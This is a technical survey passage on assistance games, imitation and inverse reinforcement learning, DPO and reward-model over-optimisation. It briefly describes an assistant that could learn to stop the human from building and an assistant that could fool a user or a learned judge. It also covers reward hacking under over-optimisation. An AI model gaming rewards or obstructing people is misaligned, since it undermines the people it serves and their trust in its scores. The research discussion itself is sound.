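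Rohin Shah, who had also led the work on learning from the state of a room, made the general case for these games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah said on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that the models were not new and that the aim was to explain why they were so attractive. He first described a system with two modules, one that works out what the person wants and another that then does it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both jobs, so it can take into account what it may learn later when choosing each action.

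*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking game that shows the difference. The human knows the recipe but can't state it. At every step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they produce the right recipe and 0 otherwise. To fill in some details, suppose there are two steps and two possible dishes. Soup takes one onion and three cups of lentils, and salad takes one onion and three cucumbers. The human wants soup, and the robot initially considers the two dishes equally likely.

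A robot with separate modules first watches the human prepare a cup of lentils and correctly concludes that the dish is soup. But the soup still needs three more units, and the human and robot together can add only two in the remaining step, so they score 0. A robot that guessed at the start would be right half the time.

A robot playing the assistance game starts with the onion, because both dishes need one. Meanwhile the human prepares lentils, which only the soup needs. In the second step both prepare lentils, and the soup is complete. The robot did useful work before it knew the dish, and it put off the step that could have ruined the meal until it could infer the dish from the human's ordinary cooking. This worked only because the human cooperated by starting with lentils. A cook working alone could just as well start with the onion, but if the human had done so here, the robot would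 not have learned which dish to make, and they would have had one more onion than they needed.

Now suppose the robot can ask which dish the human wants, but the interruption reduces the reward by 0.1. If it has to start on lentils or cucumbers at even odds, guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 and asking has 0.9. If it is already 95% sure, guessing has an expected reward of 0.95, so it should not ask. While there is still an onion to chop, the robot can wait to ask, since the human's next move may reveal the answer. If the robot instead learned in a separate stage before cooking, it would have to choose its questions without knowing which ones would matter, and might learn how the human likes cucumbers sliced when the human wants soup.

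A developer could partly solve this by alternating between the two modules, so that the robot updates its estimate after every step. But if the robot always acted on the most likely dish, it might still start with cucumbers when its guess had only about a 50% chance of being right.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved these games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to house-building in a version of Minecraft, the block-building video game. Only the human sees the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, with on the order of $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect one earns a reward of −1.

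Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't plan ahead. Paired with a simulated human, the assistant built essentially none of the house. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Rewarding it only for its own actions, and adding a term that encouraged correct blocks, raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues note that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions is risky, because it may learn to keep the human from placing any blocks.

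AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search needs to know where each move leads and what it is worth. In chess the rules settle both, but here the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so the network has to predict them. From the history so far, it produces four outputs:

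- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for every position in the grid, a probability for each type of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

To plan, the algorithm tries an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the predictions, and works out the resulting grid. It scores the step by averaging the reward over the possible blueprints. If the network gives stone a 70% chance at an empty position, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait. The algorithm repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, then estimates its value and uses the estimate to update the values of the earlier choices. After many simulations, it picks an action.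 Training moves the network's action probabilities towards those the search produced, and its other outputs towards what happened, including the true blueprint.

With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. So the finished assistant can be an ordinary policy that learned its caution in training. The theory doesn't guarantee that it will stay cautious in situations unlike those it trained on.

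They also compared AssistanceZero with two substitutes for ordinary assistants. One learned to predict human building actions and acted only when confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other started from that model and then imitated an expert human assistant. All three worked with a more realistic simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
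|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

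These results are good, but they are weak evidence on whether assistance beats a learned reward, because the comparison included no two-stage method. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether moving left was better than moving up. The imitator also had few examples to learn from, since an expert assisted in only nine of the 18 recorded sessions. AssistanceZero trained in a simulator that had access to the blueprint and could score every block, so it had to infer which house the person wanted but not what makes a house good.

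Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to extend the approach to chat assistants. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of the user's task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. An assistant trained this way would gain from asking the tenant, before it answers, whether her landlord has already agreed. It would gain less from fooling the user, because the judge can see the task description. But the judge's verdict is also a learned score, so over-optimisation remains a risk.

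### Planning costs and wrong assumptions

Planning over possible rewards takes a lot of computation, even in theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is far easier to solve than a general game in which each player has private information, but the remaining problem still has a hidden state for every combination of world state and θ. AssistanceZero handles this by predicting the blueprint one position at a time.

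*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first learning algorithms for repeated assistance games that provably run in a reasonable time. They guarantee the human and assistant a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value of the best joint policies in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Under the usual assumptions about which problems are hard, the paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general. This is a worst-case result, and particular games may be much easier.

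The robot also needs a model of the person's entire policy, because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, its belief update depends on what the person would have done with other goals as well as on what they did. If the person in the office-supplies example ignores the robot, the robot can infer from one paperclip and one staple that θ is exactly 0.5. If the person is teaching, it can infer only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

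Laidlaw and colleagues tested several such models against recordings of five people. One simulated human was trained by PPO to maximise reward with some randomness, which approximates the exponential choice formula behind reward-rational choice. It predicted real actions very poorly, and after ten minutes it had finished 99% of the house, while real people had finished 80%. A model trained only to imitate people predicted their actions best but had finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with search and reached 75%. Noisy optimality described people's behaviour badly even in a task as well defined as copying a blueprint, and the better models required data from people.

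Better data does not help if the robot never considered the true reward. The update multiplies the prior probability of each θ by a likelihood, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the human in the kitchen is soaking lentils for tomorrow and wants neither soup nor salad. A robot that considers only those two dishes will become sure of soup and so have no reason to ask. In Minecraft, the assistant treats almost any arrangement of blocks as a possible goal, but the reward depends only on the blocks, not on who places them. The reward cannot represent the preference of a player who would enjoy laying the roof herself, so the assistant will finish the roof for her.

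Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose that a robot can help a person without inferring their goal, by increasing their *empowerment*, roughly how much influence their actions have over what happens. In their illustration, a goal-inferring robot wrongly decides that a person wants to go through door B. A robot that considers empowerment opens B and C, and leaves A and D shut because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger problems, including the cooperative video game Overcooked, and reports better results than earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks. This approach needs no list of candidate rewards, but it relies instead on an objective the designer chose, that people should have more control. More options may not help someone who only wants the soup finished.

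### A person who is still learning

The original game also assumes that the human knows θ from the first move and that θ never changes. But people often find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs the person is still discovering, as with a row of unfamiliar slot machines. A robot that ignored the person's learning could do worse than no robot. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a co-author's review of the work, calls this setup probably the simplest assistance game of its kind.

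*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences when it doesn't also have to assist the agent. In the paper's example, the user of a film service tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The observer sees the user's choices but not how much the user enjoyed them, and what it can infer from those choices depends on how the user learns.

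In one model, the user follows the exponential choice formula, using estimates of each genre's appeal that converge on the truth. The observer can then infer the differences in appeal from how often the user chooses each genre. If the user has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and β is 1, thrillers beat comedies by log 2, or 0.69, and comedies beat documentaries by log 3, or 1.10. The user's early experiments distort these figures, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if the user learns fast enough and keeps choosing every genre reasonably often. The method relies on the user continuing to watch inferior genres after learning which is best, since those choices are the only evidence about how the inferior genres compare. The researchers concede that the model doesn't capture the bounded rationality of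 real people.

The other model assumes only that the user's average loss from not choosing the best option falls to zero over time. This is more plausible, but it lets the observer learn much less. A user who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or like all genres equally, and the observer can't tell which, however long it watches. The observer can still identify the best choice, using a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the user chose last and 0 to everything else. A system that maximises this reward repeats the user's last choice, so here inferring a reward achieves no more than copying. If the service lost its thrillers, neither method would indicate what to recommend instead.

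## Learning from demonstrations: copying, matching behaviour or inferring a reward

Inferring a reward from someone's film choices may have no advantage over copying those choices. Demonstrations are a better test of the difference between the two methods, because an expert demonstrates a sequence of actions in which later steps depend on earlier ones. A developer can train the policy to copy each action, train it to match the expert's overall behaviour, or infer a reward that explains the demonstrations and train the policy on that reward.

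### Copying, and how mistakes compound

*Behavioural cloning* treats learning from demonstrations as ordinary supervised learning. Each situation is an input, the expert's action is the correct output, and training makes the expert's actions as probable as possible. It needs no reward, simulator or practice, so it is the most direct method and usually takes the fewest resources. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, as in the first stage of InstructGPT, is behavioural cloning with words as the actions.

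The weakness of copying is that a policy's actions determine its next observations. Suppose a robot learns to steer down a corridor by copying a person who always keeps to the middle. If the robot drifts slightly towards one wall, it sees a view that no demonstration contained. Its next action is then little better than a guess, and may take it closer to the wall.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations the expert met, and each of T steps incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The policy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, that is 100, the loss from getting every step wrong. This can happen if all the errors fall on the first step. The policy is then right in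 99% of the expert's situations, but it always makes that first mistake and may never recover. If the errors are spread evenly and the first one makes every later step wrong, the policy gets about 37 steps wrong on average.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The developer trains a first policy on demonstrations, lets it act, and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The developer then adds these answers to the original data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. If the resulting policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it creates for itself, the excess cost is at most uεT, where u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If cost counts only disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and the bound in the example is one mistake in 100 steps.

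The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the corridor ends in a staircase, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert. DAgger also takes more of the expert's time, and people find it hard to say how they would steer a robot they aren't controlling. DAgger is still a standard remedy in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). Roboticists also have their policies commit to several actions at a time, partly because errors have fewer chances to compound when the policy makes fewer decisions.

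### Inferring a reward

A reward scores whole courses of action, so a policy trained to maximise it can learn to return to the middle of the corridor even if nobody demonstrated how. Ng and Russell also valued the reward as a shorter description of the task than a policy. Early algorithms kept the search manageable by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features.

In a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, the policy has to match the expert's average features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, express it as making this quantity as small as possible:

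$$\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[w\cdot f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w\cdot f]\big)=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\big\|$$

Here $f$ is the list of features, $w$ their weights, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\pi$ the learner's. The left-hand side finds the weights under which the expert beats the learner by the most. Suppose the expert averages 20 steps and one square of rug per trip, while the robot averages 20 steps and three squares. The gap is 2, and the weights that produce it are −1 on rug squares and 0 on steps. The algorithm trains the robot on that reward, measures the gap again and repeats. Once the averages match, the robot earns as much as the expert under any weighting, so we don't need to know the expert's weights. But if the features omit something the expert cared about, such as a child playing on the floor, the robot can match the averages and still treat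 it differently from the expert.

Many policies share the same averages, and many rewards explain the same behaviour. Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this in 2008 by adding the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how random it is. A later version of their method solves

$$\max_r\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random policy among those that match the expert, which assumes the least beyond the data. The reward has to predict how often the expert does each thing. If a person turns left at a junction nine times in ten, a reward of zero everywhere predicts an even split and fits badly. The best fit makes the reward for left higher than the reward for right by log 9, or about 2.2, as the exponential choice formula does when β is 1. Some ambiguity remains because a bonus for entering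 a room and an equal penalty for leaving it can cancel out, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the reward includes them.

The inner maximisation is a full run of reinforcement learning, and the algorithm has to repeat it as the reward changes. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone who only wants to copy the expert's behaviour should have to do all this computation.

### Skipping the reward: GAIL and IQ-Learn

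Ho and Ermon describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often it reaches each situation $s$ and takes each action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

They proved that inferring a maximum-entropy reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as solving

$$\min_\pi\; d_\psi(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})-H(\pi)$$

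where $d_\psi$ measures the mismatch between the learner's occupancy and the expert's, and ψ is whatever penalty or restriction the developer places on the reward. The reward works like a set of prices. It goes up where the expert goes more often than the learner and down where the learner goes more often, until no change of price can separate them.

When the only aim is to imitate, the reward is a means of matching behaviour, and restricting the reward determines which departures from the expert count. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features, Abbeel and Ng's distance measures the mismatch. If the reward is unrestricted, the policy must match the expert exactly. This is useless with only a few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do.

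Their algorithm, GAIL, uses a looser match. It trains a second network, the discriminator $D$, to estimate the probability that a given situation and action came from the learner and not the expert. The two networks play against each other:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D\big]-\lambda H(\pi)\Big\}$$

The learner's reward at each step is effectively −log $D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action is the learner's. The reward is 0.11 when $D$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $D$ is 0.1. The developer updates the discriminator on new attempts, improves the policy a little, and repeats.

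On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of how many demonstrations it had. It matched the expert on Humanoid, a walking task where behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Two methods restricted to weighted features did worse than random actions on Ant. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simulated arm. GAIL also needed a lot of practice, about as much as was needed to train the experts on the true reward.

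GAIL is only partly a direct method, because it removes the inner run of reinforcement learning but still trains the policy on a learned score. If the policy ends up matching the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the score no longer distinguishes between actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that GAIL doesn't recover the reward function. A developer therefore couldn't use GAIL to inspect the expert's goal or reuse that goal elsewhere.

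Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between reward and policy by learning a single function, $Q(s,a)$. It estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards, including a bonus for randomness. Everything else follows from it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

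$V$ is the value of being in a situation, and $s'$ is the situation that comes next. If crossing a rug has a $Q$ of 1 and walking round it has a $Q$ of 3, the policy walks round with probability 0.88. If walking round leads to a spot worth 2.5 and γ is 0.9, the reward for doing so is 3 − 2.25, or 0.75. Over the length of a demonstration, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\phi\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$$

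The first term raises the reward implied for the expert's actions, and the curve φ stops that reward from growing without limit. The second term lowers the value of the starting point, which prevents $Q$ from rising across all actions.

Garg and colleagues gave each method one demonstration of five simulated tasks:

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
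| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

GAIL had equalled the expert on Humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests, so its collapse here may be partly due to the shortage of data and to how sensitive such contests are to small implementation details. On Hopper, the reward that Garg and colleagues recovered from $Q$ had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. They acknowledge that the recovered reward depends on how the environment responds to actions, because the formula for $r$ subtracts the value of the state the action leads to. A developer therefore can't simply move the reward to an environment that responds differently.

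### What a reward adds to fine-tuning a language model

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Copying causes a version of the corridor problem called *exposure bias*. In training, the model predicts each token from text that an expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If the assistant opens its reply about the lease by citing the wrong clause, it must continue from a sentence that no housing lawyer would have written. Researchers often blame this mismatch when models repeat themselves or produce gibberish, though they don't agree on the cause. The comparison with steering also somewhat overstates the problem, because a model can correct a mistake in the next sentence.

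Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has written itself, which the reward scores. When the reward comes from demonstrations, the aim is still to write as the expert would. A reward fitted to comparisons can in principle help the model surpass the expert, since people often recognise a better reply than they could write. But this works only if the reward is accurate and the examples leave room for improvement. When skilled writers produced the examples, much of the benefit credited to the reward may come simply from the model training on its own text. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, likewise suggest two possible sources of the benefit: the reward model's ability to generalise and the model's training on its own text.

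Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that supervised fine-tuning already fits a reward of a kind. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the next situation is never in doubt. If γ is 1 and φ leaves the reward unchanged, the IQ-Learn objective for one demonstration becomes

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

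The values regroup because each step ends where the next begins, and the finished text has a value of zero. This leaves the log-probability of the expert's tokens, the same quantity that fine-tuning maximises. A fine-tuned model therefore has an implicit reward for every token, but this reward contains no information about the expert that fine-tuning lacked.

Li and colleagues then used the implicit reward for further training. They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 examples, and scored each token by how much more probable it was under the finished model than under a copy saved halfway through. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a calculation of overtime pay, the wrong digit received a low score. They then trained each model further on the same prompts, with these scores as the reward. On three sets of instructions, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers better than those from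 plain fine-tuning in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the halfway copy, the rate fell to between 40% and 51%, because the reward was then a total of log-probabilities, which tends to be higher for short answers. The method did improve on plain fine-tuning, but its reward is higher for whatever the second half of fine-tuning had made more likely, so the extra training may simply have pushed the model further in that direction.

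Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model. In each round, they paired every demonstration with the current policy's answer to the same prompt, labelled the demonstration as preferred, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to the pairs, and trained the policy on that reward. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against a much larger model rose from 24% to 33%. However, the larger model had written the demonstrations, and its developers had trained it on human comparisons. Human preferences therefore influenced the small model indirectly, although its own training used no human preference labels.

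In the second experiment, which used a dialogue dataset, the policy's score on the conversation test MT-Bench rose from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. SPIN, a rival method that trains the policy directly on similar pairs, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second, so using a separate reward was more stable here. The reward became better overall at predicting which of two replies people prefer, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing. A reward trained to favour demonstrations over the policy's answers can't learn much about safety if the two rarely differ in how safe they are.

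### Reasoning that the demonstrations leave out

An inferred reward is more clearly useful when a demonstration gives the expert's answer without the reasoning behind it. To copy such an answer properly, a model that reasons before replying would have to sum the answer's probability over every chain of reasoning that might lead to it, and there are far too many. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by letting the model reason freely and rewarding only the final answer. A critic compares the model's answer with the expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The model is rewarded when the critic picks wrongly, and both get a partial reward if the critic declares a tie. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and training would become unstable.

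This is close to GAIL, except that one language model serves as both the policy and the discriminator. It beat the best methods that had no answer-checking program by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on mathematics. Its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than theirs. On the puzzle, it nearly matched training with a checker. The poetry result is the most relevant because no program can check a poem, but it is also the only one that depends on another model's judgement.

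In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to score reasoning, using demonstrations that included the expert's reasoning. A critic trained only to tell the expert's reasoning from the model's may learn to recognise the expert's style. They therefore counted the model's own reasoning as good when it reached the expert's answer, and added expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but only when they picked the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. With one model on school mathematics, the score was 70.1% with fine-tuning, 85.8% with a reward based on the critic's score at the last token, and 38.4% with a reward based on its scores at every token. The method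 needs no external checker, but on questions with one right answer, comparing final answers with the expert's provides much the same information as a checker.

### Which benefits need a reward

A policy can learn to recover from its own mistakes without a reward model if something evaluates its actions. DAgger uses the expert for this, and GAIL uses a discriminator that the developer can discard after training. The distillation now common among frontier models resembles DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the expert. The teacher can even be the same model as the student, with a demonstration added to its prompt. Practice is also much easier to arrange for a language model than for a robot, which needs a simulator or a physical environment. However, distillation needs a teacher that can respond to whatever the student writes. A developer who has only a fixed set of demonstrations needs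 another source of feedback, such as an inferred reward.

Adapting to changed conditions is a stronger reason to infer a reward, as the Lunar Lander test by Baur and colleagues showed, though the policy must also be retrained. A reward from IQ-Learn would be riskier for this because it depends on the physics of the original environment. This kind of transfer hardly arises for language models, because adding a token to a text always works the same way. For them, transfer means using the reward on new kinds of question or to train a different model, and Fanconi and colleagues report that their reward carried over in most of the cases they tried.

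A reward can also be useful after training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that only reward models let a system improve its output at the time of use, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Fanconi and colleagues gained up to 17.4 points by choosing among 16 answers this way, and their critic located the faulty step in a piece of reasoning with up to 86.1% accuracy. A directly trained policy has an implicit reward, so in theory it could do the scoring itself. Zeng and colleagues tested this with the policies trained by SPIN. When used to predict which of two replies people would prefer, the implicit rewards were right 44% of the time after one round and 39% after two, worse than guessing, while the separate reward model reached 70%.

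## Direct Preference Optimization: training on comparisons without a reward model

The implicit rewards that did badly in that test use a formula from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence has an exact formula. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so a developer can fit the policy to people's choices in a single step.

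### From reward to policy and back

For each prompt, the reinforcement-learning stage of the two-stage method looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. To find it, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of every reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by whatever number makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

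Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the assistant has only two possible replies to the question about the lease, and the reference policy gives the short one a probability of 0.2 and the long one 0.8. Their rewards are 1.2 and 0.3, as before, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the short reply's probability by 11.0 and the long one's by 1.8. Dividing by $Z$, which is 3.66, gives the short reply a probability of 0.60.

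For a real language model nobody can calculate $Z$, because the sum runs over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy being trained and the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

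This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent of this form that predicts the same choices and has the same best policy, so the substitution loses no generality.

Suppose training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen reply in one pair by 2 and lowered that of the rejected reply by 1. The chosen reply is now 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The modelled chance that a rater picks the chosen reply is σ(0.3), or 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.554. Before training, both changes were zero, the chance was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

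The next update pushes the chosen reply's log-probability up and the rejected reply's down, each with a weight of β × (1 − 0.574), or 0.043. If the model ranked the pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.3, the weight would be 0.057, so pairs that the model gets wrong have more influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. β also determines how far the policy moves. To reach the margin of 0.9 in the lease example, the odds of the short reply against the long one must change by a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,100. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

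### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this stage, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

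The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. DPO's win rate also fell less when words were chosen more randomly. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, the win rates against human-written summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

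The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the 2.8-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning, so they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. They considered this a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did about as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per reply. This was a good result for a simple method, but it didn't settle how DPO compares with PPO on dialogue.

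### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO makes preference training close to ordinary supervised learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it needs no separate reward model, no sampling from the policy during training, and no value head, the extra component PPO uses to predict future reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that this saves memory. Training still needs the reference policy's probabilities, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can halve peak memory by computing these in advance.

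The savings let many more people do preference training. According to Lambert, researchers took a few months to work out that DPO needs unusually low learning rates, and developers then used it for Zephyr-β in October 2023 and later for Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and other models.

DPO saves computation and engineering work, but it needs the same human comparisons as the two-stage method. It also can't train on prompts that lack comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's policy did.

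DPO improves faithfulness even less. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and fits one implicit reward to everybody's choices, so it still averages the preferences of raters who disagree. Lambert describes DPO as "learning a reward model at its core". DPO also treats every pair as equally informative, whether the rater strongly preferred the short reply about the lease or chose almost at random. Like the reward model's loss, DPO's loss doesn't include the tenant's reasons.

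### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in one of their runs. They left open whether training without a separate reward model avoids over-optimisation.

The standard measurements of overoptimization in reward models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge a policy at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the team used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train smaller reward models with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models. As training went on, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

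If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, and in effect only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings. Collecting new judgements during training, which cured the endless rallies in Pong, slows the decline in reward models too, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining helps less than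 the one before.

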